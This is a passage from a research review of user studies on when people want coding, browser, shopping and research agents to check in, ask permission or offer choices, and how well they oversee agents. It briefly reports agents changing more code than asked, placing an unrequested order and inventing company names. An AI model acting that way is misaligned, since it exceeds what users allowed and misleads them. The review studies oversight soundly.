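Wu and colleagues recruited developers over five weeks in August and September 2026, some through LinkedIn posts and referrals and others through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. They excluded 251 submissions for being completed too quickly, all from the LinkedIn and referral group. Completion times in that group fell into two clusters, so they set the cut-off between them, at 13 minutes. That left 124 people from that group and 79 from Prolific. The main results pointed the same way in both groups, which is reassuring after such heavy screening. The participants were volunteers who already used agents, half of them daily, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

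Of these developers, 65% wanted a check-in before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. When they stepped in themselves, they more often cited misunderstanding than high stakes. They intervened because the agent had misread the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

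That figure may be low because permission prompts catch dangerous commands before anyone has to interrupt. In the same survey, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions. Risky commands are presumably also rarer than misunderstandings.

Developers tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Among those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or budget, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the rest. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands. Developers may therefore want check-ins before production changes more on principle than because of experience, though some groups were small enough that the study could have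 missed a real link.

### Why the developer matters more than the activity

Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate from 1 to 5 how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Developers gave testing a 4 or 5 most often (53%), followed by documentation (51%). Planning came last at 34%, just below security and compliance at 39%. This order would make sense if developers give agents less autonomy when more is at stake, because a bad test is usually easy to fix, while a bad plan can spoil everything built on it. But developers disagreed about every activity. Even for testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision, and 13% let it plan independently.

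Wu and colleagues modeled each rating as the sum of an overall average, the developer's general tendency to rate high or low, the activity's general tendency to be rated high or low, and a remainder. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, differences between activities for 2.1%, and the remainder for 70.3%.

These percentages are shares of variance, which exaggerates the contrast a little. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, developers' leanings would have a standard deviation of about 0.63 points and activities' leanings about 0.17. Swapping one developer for another would typically change a rating three to four times as much as swapping one activity for another.

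The 2.1% doesn't put a ceiling on how much stakes matter, because the same activity can involve very different stakes. Testing could mean testing a hobby game or the software in an insulin pump. If a developer works only on insulin pumps and supervises everything closely, that caution appears in the model as a difference between developers. If the same person also builds a website and supervises that work less closely, the difference ends up in the remainder, mixed with measurement error. Some developers may also give higher numbers on any scale. To measure the effect of stakes, researchers could ask developers to rate the same activity twice, once for a throwaway prototype and once for a live system.

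### What the same developers say they approve

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with an agent's actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. With 203 respondents, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

"At least one type" is an easy bar to meet, because the survey listed seven. For single types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers seem to be more careful with sensitive files, though about a fifth still often approved those requests without close review.

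Much of this comes from the same developers, who often approve several types of action with little or no review. If developers' habits for the seven types were independent, at least 81% of developers would often do this for at least one type (1 − 0.79⁷, using the lowest of the seven rates, 21%). The actual share was 64%.

Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

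One possible reason is that people in high-stakes work rely on other protections. Half of all respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes, and a developer whose agent can't reach the live system has less reason to study each prompt. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy compensated with more safeguards, as none of the 110 pairings they tested was significant.

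Heavier use could also produce the pattern, since someone who works with agents all day sees more prompts and hears about more serious failures. Wu and colleagues checked this for the developers who knew of problems, and the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They report no such adjustment for the safety-critical group.

Another possible explanation is that some people tick more boxes and choose higher frequencies whatever the question. They would then be more likely to say both that they work on safety-critical systems and that they often approve without looking. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their results in general. The finding about safety-critical developers is based on 65 people's self-reports and needs to be confirmed with logs before anyone relies heavily on it.

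### Can people be careful about risk and still careless overall?

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access.

This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because the two surveys make different comparisons. Salerno and colleagues asked people to compare how they handle risky and routine requests, while the result for safety-critical developers compares one group of people with another. For example, a hobbyist might read 50% of routine prompts and 80% of risky ones, while a medical software developer reads 30% and 60%. Both are more careful when the stakes are higher, but the medical developer is less careful than the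 hobbyist in both cases.

People may also describe their intentions when a survey asks about their habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they pay close attention but didn't say they read the requests carefully. They may pay attention in some other way, such as checking only the file name, or they may have chosen the answer that sounds responsible.

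Deadlines can make developers fall even further short of the checking they intend to do. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of it, tested that it worked, and shipped it. Important work often comes with deadlines, so developers can have less time to check when they have more reason to.

Neither survey observed anyone answering an approval prompt, and the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's trial had nothing of their own to lose. A researcher would need records of how long developers spend on each prompt, matched to what the command could have damaged, to find out what people do when the stakes are real. Even then, a quick approval isn't always careless, because the developer may have seen the same command many times.

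### When people would rather keep the work

For some jobs, users don't want the agent to act even with their approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act with full administrator rights. One interviewee would probably install drivers or change system settings themselves. Another asks why when an agent is about to delete something, and prefers to delete it themselves even if the reason is good.

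Choudhuri and colleagues found a similar reluctance among developers at Microsoft. They emailed a survey to 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. They kept 448 and discarded the rest, mostly because the written answers were too short to grade. From the remaining answers they extracted 1,535 statements about particular tasks. Three language models then used fixed rules to grade each statement by the most autonomy the developer would accept.

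In 74% of these statements, the developer required at least a sign-off on the AI's work, including those who wanted only suggestions or no AI at all. In another 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% it could work with minimal human involvement. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the typical developer wanted the AI to make suggestions but not act. One developer explained that a mistake in design "can derail entire projects".

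Developers in the survey rated how important each task was and how responsible they felt for its outcome, which are both close to measures of stakes. Importance made no detectable difference to the autonomy they would accept. Each step up the researchers' responsibility scale lowered the odds of letting AI produce the work at all by about 18%. Responsibility had no clear effect on whether developers would let their sign-off become optional, the point at which a check-in is no longer required.

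If that holds up, accountable developers protect themselves by doing more of the work rather than by requiring extra sign-offs on work they hand over. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because the estimated effect on sign-offs was in the same direction and about half as large, and the two margins of error overlap heavily. Neither measure captures how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could undo it.

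Choudhuri and colleagues also support the finding that accepted autonomy varies more between developers than between tasks. Everything they measured, including the type of task and the developer's experience and attitude to risk, explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Accounting for each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised that to 49%.

The two surveys group security work differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about it. Wu and colleagues found that security gets little autonomy and testing gets the most. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers accept more autonomy in "Quality & Risk", a category that combines security with testing and code review, than in ordinary coding. Developers at Microsoft also often described AI in this category as an extra safeguard that looks for bugs and vulnerabilities, which is much less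 risky than letting an agent rewrite the login system.

Developers can also reduce the stakes, which removes some of the need for check-ins. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to grant more autonomy. Firmer limits on what the agent could do appeared in 34% of the 175 answers, and ways to limit or undo the damage in 19%. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action". *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers by some of the same researchers, found that developers similarly wanted explicit limits on an AI's authority and wanted it to have only the access it needs for the job. A developer who gets such limits may turn off permission prompts and still care a great deal about the stakes.

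### How far may a shopping agent go?

Surveys of developers leave "stakes" fairly vague. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) varied specific risks one at a time. It used 270 cases in which a shopping agent has found an item of clothing or a hotel for someone. Fifteen annotators took the shopper's role and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically.

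Each case started from a favourable version in which the item suited the shopper, the product information settled the shopper's main concern, returns were possible, the price was normal and there was no rush. The researchers then changed only one feature.

Even in the favourable version, most answers withheld permission for an automatic purchase. Some of the changes moved people further from it:

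| | Don't buy | Ask first | Buy automatically |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Everything favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Item a poor match for the shopper's taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained low price from an unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

The suspicious offer made people more cautious, but the share choosing "ask first" fell from 52% to 37% because more people ruled out the purchase altogether. Counting only requests for confirmation would therefore make people seem less careful.

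Shimizu and colleagues report that the point at which annotators wanted the agent to check in also shifted sharply when product information was missing or conflicting and when the sale was final. Annotators agreed most about whether the purchase could be reversed and least about price and taste. A low-stock warning made them more cautious when the product information was already poor, although such warnings are usually meant to hurry people into buying.

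The study provides less evidence about the amount of money at risk because it stated prices as a fraction of what each shopper was willing to spend on that kind of item. A $20 shirt and a $400 hotel room could therefore look equally expensive. Annotators allowed automatic purchase in 50% of hotel answers and 25% of clothing answers. This suggests that the size of the bill was not the main concern, but the two sets of cases also differed in other ways.

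People disagreed a lot here as well. Agreement between annotators was about 0.25, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement reflects stable personal standards. A simple model trained on one person's answers predicted that person's other answers correctly about 72% of the time in the median case, while a model trained on everyone else's answers was correct between 30% and 68% of the time. But nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from people changing their minds.

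Fifteen people playing a role can't establish how shoppers in general behave. Two of them were also researchers on the study, and one of these two supplied nearly a quarter of the 1,110 answers. But the outside annotators were also reluctant to allow automatic purchases, withholding permission in 56% of their answers in the favourable version. Similarly, in a survey of 25,590 people, cited by Shimizu and colleagues, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. Users of browser agents also want to make the important choices themselves.

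### Complex tasks are not always risky ones

Anthropic sampled 998,481 agent actions from its public interface, which other companies use to build products, and had Claude judge each one. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This would suggest that people supervise less as the stakes rise only if the more complex tasks were also the more serious ones.

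But complexity describes how difficult a task is, while stakes depend on what happens if it goes wrong. The two can come apart in either direction:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Simple | Editing a line of code | Emailing a customer |
| Complex | Writing a compiler | Moving a hospital's live records to a new system |

Anthropic's examples include the line of code, the compiler and the email. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, takes a lot of skill to write, but a broken one does no harm while it sits in a test folder. The email takes seconds, but nobody can take it back once it's sent. The drop from 87% to 67% doesn't show how many customer emails involved a human.

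Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. We can infer almost nothing about human involvement in the irreversible actions from the overall rate, because there are so few of them. The rate for the other actions would be 72.8% if a human took part in every irreversible action and 73.6% if a human took part in none. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the involvement rate for the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in its sample.

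These involvement figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. Involvement also isn't always a check-in. But a company may review an agent's work later, which the figures would miss because Anthropic can't see it.

Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, which seems low for something that can lose money. Anthropic can't tell whether such trades went through, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking groups are tests.

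Few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. That may be because people give risky agents less autonomy, but few groups would be high in both even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. For example, if 5% of groups were high in risk and 20% were high in autonomy, only 1% would be high in both by chance.

Irreversible actions are rare, so check-ins reserved for them could be infrequent. At 0.8%, one action in 125 would trigger a prompt. If a coding session had 40 actions, a user would see about one prompt every three sessions. The rate may be quite different in coding, and the prompts wouldn't be spread evenly across users. Someone whose agent answers customer emails all day would see them constantly, and many would concern harmless messages, because an action can be irreversible without mattering much.

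### People bring consequential work to chat

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people delegated consequential or high-stakes tasks in about 37% of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. About a third of the conversations involved no task whose stakes Claude could judge. Of the rest, 44% were consequential and another 12% high-stakes. Anthropic announced that the study, from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, had found people delegating consequential tasks in "over half of Claude conversations", but that share (56%) applies only to those whose stakes Claude could judge.

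The label "consequential" also covers fairly ordinary office work. Shao and colleagues applied it to tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could do significant damage inside an organisation. Their examples include a guide for new employees and a client email that needs careful wording. The high-stakes group, about 8% of all conversations, is closer to what most people would call serious, and includes contracts, regulatory filings and software releases that affect thousands of users.

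People stayed more involved when the stakes were higher. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. People used Claude's answer unchanged in 13% of high-stakes conversations, down from 21% of trivial ones. But high-stakes tasks also tend to be longer and harder. Drafting a contract would take more messages than drafting a birthday greeting even if the stakes were the same. Comparing equally difficult tasks with different stakes would show how much of the extra involvement comes from caution.

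Chat also differs from an agent because Claude stops after every answer, and the user still has to sign the contract or send the filing. The study excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for handing whole tasks to an agent. People's willingness to get help with a serious document therefore doesn't show that they would let an agent submit it.

The labels are rather uncertain. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations and reworded it until Claude's answers matched their own on all ten. A classifier that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score would be weak evidence even on new conversations. It is weaker here because they had used the same ten conversations to improve the wording. According to Anthropic, some questions from its outside partners worked well on those public conversations but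 produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

People mainly reworked Claude's answer in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in 52% of those about high-stakes tasks. The share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. This result is the most relevant to oversight, but also the hardest to interpret. Shao and colleagues first describe it as people scrutinising the answer most closely before relying on it, but later warn that it might mean weaker oversight where oversight matters most.

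Both could be true of different people. A lawyer who asks Claude to explain a clause may be testing it, while a tenant who asks the same thing may have no other way to understand the lease. The tenant is paying just as much attention but is in a much worse position to catch a mistake. Counting the questions people ask can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to plant errors in the answers and see who notices them.

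## What do users of browser agents want to be asked about?

People who use browser agents want to approve purchases and other serious steps before the agent takes them, much as developers want a check-in before an agent changes production code. They also want to make some choices themselves, such as which of several equally cheap products to buy. An ordinary permission prompt doesn't let them do this, because the agent has already chosen by the time the prompt appears. The studies are small, and none directly compares asking users to approve an action with asking them to make a choice.

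### Watching an agent work on live websites

Most of a coding agent's mistakes are in files, and the developer can usually restore an earlier version. A browser agent acts on live websites, where a shop may refuse to cancel an order. Its mistakes can also be harder to find afterwards, because a developer can read the changed code, but a user may not notice a box the agent left ticked three pages earlier. Supervising a browser agent therefore depends much more on watching it work, which is hard because the screen keeps changing.

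*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this on 16 mock websites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. The 22 participants did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping counted as an objection.

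Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had chosen something. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked. One of them accepted its choice of bin bags, then revisited the site, noticed that the bags might be a smaller size, and no longer wanted them.

Oversight still helped. On ten sites, participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone, and on two they avoided it less often. On the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. (Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties.) Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so the results for individual sites are uncertain. Some of this protection came from participants ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which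 left the task unfinished.

Many of the first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), who tried the agents Operator and Manus, were unsure what role to play while the agent ran. Some wrote very detailed opening prompts to keep the agent from going astray, in effect answering its questions in advance.

### When people take over

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an experimental agent called CowPilot. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for up to $2,000, and chose another ten themselves, most of which were requests for information. CowPilot highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it go ahead, pause it or take over the browser.

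People took about one step for every five the agent took on the standard tasks, and about one for every six on their own tasks. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human steps, but its averages per task imply only about 500.

Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, or met something it couldn't handle, such as a captcha. Some stopped it early to prevent an irreversible mistake, especially if the same task had already gone wrong once. They also stepped in when the agent was heading for a result they didn't want, often because they hadn't said what they wanted. People asking for toothpaste, for instance, tended not to mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A clarifying question could have prevented that kind of takeover, but not one caused by an error such as a misplaced click.

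Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four types, based on how often they took over, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users hardly ever stepped in.
- Collaborative users stepped in fairly early, did something brief and handed control back.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and kept swapping control with the agent.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

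The researchers set the number of groups at four, so the method would have produced four types from any data, and with 20 people the groups average only five members. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the runs that frustrated them most may be missing. Even so, some people never stepped in and others did so constantly, so one pause frequency seems unlikely to suit them all.

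### Does it help to pause only when the user would step in?

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user was about to step in. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The best model predicted 16 interventions and was right about eight, so it missed 29 of the actual interventions. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a model that never predicted an intervention. The paper reports a 61.4–63.4% improvement in accuracy, but these are percentage points, and the comparison is with untrained models that scored only 18–24%.

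The researchers built a smaller model, which had also caught eight of the 37 interventions, into the live agent and adapted it to the different types of user. The agent then paused only when it predicted that the user would step in. Ratings were 36.8% higher on average across six questions, such as whether the agent matched the user's preferences and whether it saved time.

This result is weaker than it looks. Only four of the original 20 participants came back, so the researchers recruited 12 new people and compared all 16 people's ratings of the new agent with the original group's earlier ratings of the old one. They didn't randomly assign anyone to either version. They report no significant difference between returning and new participants, but on two of the six questions the difference would probably have been significant at the usual 5% level. With only four returning participants, the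 test would miss most differences anyway.

Even a properly randomised comparison would not show why people preferred the new agent. Because it pauses only occasionally, it interrupts far less than an agent that asks for approval at every step, even if its timing is poor. Participants liked this, rating the agent 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. Comparing it with an agent that pauses equally rarely but at random would show whether its predictions improve on random timing.

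### Approving an action and choosing between options

Suppose someone asks a browser agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and the shop has three flavours at the same price. The agent could pick lemon and ask whether to add it to the cart. This permission prompt lets the user stop an unwanted purchase. The agent could instead list the three flavours with their ratings and ask which one the user wants. This clarifying question lets the user get the flavour they like. Someone who sees only the permission prompt can refuse the lemon, but has little reason to unless they know about the other flavours.

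Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were frustrated when Operator chose among several reasonable options without consulting them. It did ask for confirmation before placing orders, and they almost always examined those requests before approving. They were happy for it to fill in forms and search through settings. One participant wanted both kinds of check-in for the same purchase, first choosing from the top three options and then confirming the choice.

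The complaints come from interviews, and the paper doesn't report how many participants made them. These participants had watched recordings, spent none of their own money and never tried an agent that offered choices.

Confirmation also works poorly when the user can't see what is wrong. In an earlier round of tests, Operator stopped to ask on five of the 16 manipulative sites, including one that made registration look compulsory when it wasn't. The people overseeing it avoided the manipulation on those sites between 25% and 82% of the time.

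Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, provide better evidence because they built an agent that does offer choices. They first had four blind or low-vision people use an ordinary browser agent for a week. Of 576 feasible requests, 182 (32%) went wrong because the agent decided something the user hadn't specified. In 107 of these, the user had left out a detail such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted the request. In nearly all the cases discussed in interviews, the users hadn't realised there was a choice, and a simple yes-or-no prompt would not have told them.

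At each step, Morae checks whether a detail is missing or more than one option fits. If so, it pauses and shows the user a short form with the options. Ten other blind and low-vision people tried it on tasks such as buying the highest-rated beer from Target and changing a calendar event. They also used Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae extends, and all ten preferred Morae.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
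| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |

These users preferred Morae even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. Morae also failed less often, so the delay may matter less than it seems. If the times are averages over nine tasks with each agent, Morae took about 212 seconds per successful task, compared with 200 for Operator and 193 for TaxyAI.

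Blind users could have preferred Morae for reasons other than its pauses. It plays a sound for each action and announces when it has finished. It also runs in the user's own browser, while Operator showed images of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read.

Operator also paused to ask users at times. In a separate test on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause, it paused at exactly the right step in 51% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 66% for Morae. About four in ten of each agent's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator. Needless pauses may partly explain this gap, but OpenAI had also trained Operator specifically for this kind of work.

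An agent that lists the options might help sighted users too, though perhaps less, since they can see the other flavours on the page. In the study by Tang and colleagues, where participants could see the page, one said the agent had clicked on a product before they noticed there were others.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a research agent that proposes a plan for the user to edit and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Six of the 12 similarly wanted more clarifying questions, and two of those six wanted the questions grouped into one interruption. Four participants wanted to suggest an alternative at an approval prompt, instead of only accepting or rejecting.

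One of their tasks shows how users can miss a choice that the agent makes for them. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. The agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

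Together, these studies make it likely that many users want choices as well as confirmations, but they don't show how much each matters to them. The judgments about automatic purchases that Shimizu and colleagues collected don't help, because "ask first" could mean asking for confirmation or offering a choice. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same agent and shopping list, and randomly varying whether the agent asked nothing, asked for confirmation, offered options or did both. Afterwards, they would show participants everything the agent had passed over and ask whether they would swap any of their purchases.

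### Can a record of the agent's assumptions replace a question?

An agent can't ask about every small decision, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested ways to show people the decisions it had made without asking them. In a second study, 12 people judged whether finished answers were correct, using three new summaries and, if they wanted, Magentic-UI's full log. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study.

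Participants disagreed widely about how they wanted to follow the agent's work, and each of the four displays was at least one person's favourite and another's least favourite. The most popular display on average listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it recognised 65% of the wrong answers, compared with 39% for people using a flowchart of the agent's steps, although the tasks also differed between displays. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

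The researchers then improved the list of requirements and assumptions and tried it on 12 new people. Those who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds, down from 271 with the ordinary log. But participants judged 77% of answers correctly, up from 73%, too small a gain to mean much with 12 people. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). Listing assumptions afterwards therefore seems a doubtful substitute for asking about the important ones, though nobody has compared the two.

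### Tasks people keep away from the agent

Some users of browser agents, like some developers, keep certain tasks away from the agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, interviewed 14 people who had used such agents and analysed 221 Reddit posts about problems with them. One interviewee, a product manager, chose not to use an agent for sensitive business documents. Another used a second device to limit what the agent could reach. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one participant didn't want the agent to help with shopping because they would be spending their own money.

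These people have different worries, and a check-in would address only some of them. A permission prompt can stop an agent from overspending. It helps much less when someone fears that a confidential document will leak, because the agent may already have sent the contents to its maker's servers to read them.

People who do use agents can also find the check-ins exhausting. Interviewees told Zhang and colleagues that they might as well have done the work themselves, because agents were slow and kept asking for confirmation even on simple tasks. One had to solve a captcha every time the agent booked tickets. A software engineer thought every sensitive operation should wait for a person, but wanted those requests only at "critical junctures". But one Reddit user complained that an agent had accidentally ordered two items without telling them.

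Zhang and colleagues sought out bad experiences, so their study can't show how common these attitudes are. Usage logs wouldn't show the product manager's caution, because tasks that people withhold from the agent leave no record.

### What Comet's usage data cover

The largest study of a deployed browser agent, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), contains little about check-ins. It analyses hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025 in Comet, a browser made by Perplexity, where most of the researchers work. The main results cover who used Comet's agent, how heavily and for what, but not how often people approved an action, refused one or took over.

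In a sample of 100,000 agent users, the five most common tasks were help with course exercises, summarising research, creating and editing documents, searching for products and searching for research. These tasks made up about 35% of requests, and most of them don't commit the user to anything. Shopping accounted for 10%, but that includes comparing products as well as buying them. Many users may therefore seldom reach a step they would want to confirm, though they could still care which sources or products the agent picks.

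People who got access to Comet in July made nine times as many agent requests per person as those who got it in October. The July group had about five times as long to make them, and its members either subscribed to Perplexity's most expensive plan or were selected from a waiting list, so the difference may not reflect growing reliance on the agent. Yang and colleagues excluded anyone who had opted out of having their data kept for training, and everything done in private browsing mode. This probably removed some of the most cautious users and some of the most sensitive tasks.

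Confirmation counts from Comet would be hard to interpret, because a low number of refusals could mean that Comet rarely asked its users for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of deployed agents and their safety features, reports that Comet proceeds on its own once the user has started it, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations.

Figures on takeovers would need to separate those the agent needs, such as logging in or solving a captcha, from those in which the user disagrees with it. Otherwise, a user who often has to type in passwords would seem to distrust the agent. To learn about choices, a company would also have to record the options its agent passed over, because it couldn't tell from a log of approved orders whether a user wanted lemon or never found out that there were other flavours.

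## Do research agents' users want to be consulted, and does consulting them keep them in charge?

Frequent users of research agents say they want more influence over the research, especially once it is under way. But consulting them doesn't necessarily keep them in charge. In one experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied but checked its recommendation less. In another, professional analysts made every choice of method themselves, but they mostly chose the options their agent argued for, which had been picked by coin flip.

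### A few questions, then minutes alone

Research agents mostly consult users before they start, by asking clarifying questions or showing a plan that the user can edit. They then work alone for several minutes or longer.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a report on heating an old house. The agent might ask about the budget and the local climate, then list the topics it will cover. The user deletes solar panels from the list, adds noise levels and presses start. If the user rents the house but forgot to mention it, the agent may never ask, and ten minutes later the user gets a long report on heat pumps that only the landlord could install.

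In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users of research agents to run a task in their preferred product and say aloud when they would want to intervene. All eight wanted a way to steer the agent while it worked. One sometimes noticed the research drifting off course but could "only watch helplessly". Another wanted to tell the agent to search more widely or to follow up a key finding in depth. Participants suggested letting users pause the run, change its priorities or add requirements partway through.

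These eight people probably wanted more involvement than most users do. Two had helped develop research agents, and Pan and colleagues had asked all eight to pick a task they would want to take an active part in. Some of the complaints may be out of date, since OpenAI's research agent now lets users interrupt a run to change its focus.

Wanting to steer is also different from wanting check-ins. The features these users suggested let the user decide when to step in, whereas a check-in makes the agent wait for an answer, possibly while the user is away. Some people want both. Half of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a similar agent wanted it to ask more clarifying questions.

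### Tools for stepping in

People can't steer an agent well if they can't see what it is doing. One of the eight users complained that OpenAI's product showed when it was searching or reading but not what it was searching for. Pan and colleagues therefore built an agent that displays a running commentary, the full text of what it finds, and a diagram linking each search to the notes that depend on it. The user can stop the agent at any point and send it a message.

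In their demonstration, a headhunter asks an agent to find the Chinese founders in a group of new start-ups. She sees the agent searching haphazardly, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later she notices a string of error messages, discovers that the agent has invented some of the company names, and tells it to stick to the list.

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an agent that also lets the user change its plan at any point during the run. The agent keeps the plan in an ordinary to-do file. When the user presses pause, the software holds back all calls to the language model. The user can then rewrite the plan, correct a file or run a command before letting the agent continue.

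Fifteen frequent users tried the system that Pan and colleagues built and liked it. On average, they rated it 4.4 out of 5 for flexible steering and 4.8 for showing what the agent was doing. Some wanted more control, such as the ability to delete or edit information the agent had already collected.

These ratings don't show that steering improved the research. The participants had just taken a guided tour led by the system's makers, and they compared the system with their usual product from memory. The system did well on standard tests of research agents, but those tests involved no users.

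Usage data could show how people respond to the check-ins they already get, most usefully how often they edit a research plan and how often they skip the agent's questions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) instead reports the kinds of research work people do. Data analysis, for example, made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions studied. Even a count of edited plans would be ambiguous, because a user who leaves a plan alone may have approved of it or may not have read it.

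### Does the user's information survive the run?

Someone who answers an agent's questions and then leaves is relying on it to use the answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, tested whether agents do so by giving them the same task for two versions of a user who differed in one fact. In one task, planning a two-week backpacking trip in Southeast Asia, both versions were computer science students from Suzhou who liked museums and cheap, clean hostels, but one was a man and the other a woman.

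The agents received no further input from the user. Language models then judged whether the agents' searches, drafts and final reports suited one version of the user, the other, both or neither. Liu and colleagues turned these judgements into a score. A score of 1 means each version of the user got advice suited specifically to them, and 0 means the changed fact made no difference.

Final reports averaged 0.83 and searches averaged 0.15. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one search covers much less than a whole report. But the changed fact clearly affected the recommendations, even though the agents investigated much the same topics for both users.

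This favors asking questions at the start, but it makes the run harder to supervise. Someone watching the searches could easily conclude that the agent had forgotten about them. In tests with two distinguishing facts, none of the 266 searches reflected both, but 25 of the 29 final reports that the models could classify did. Users would also have little to comment on partway through, because in 84 of the 86 runs that included both searches and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft only after its last search.

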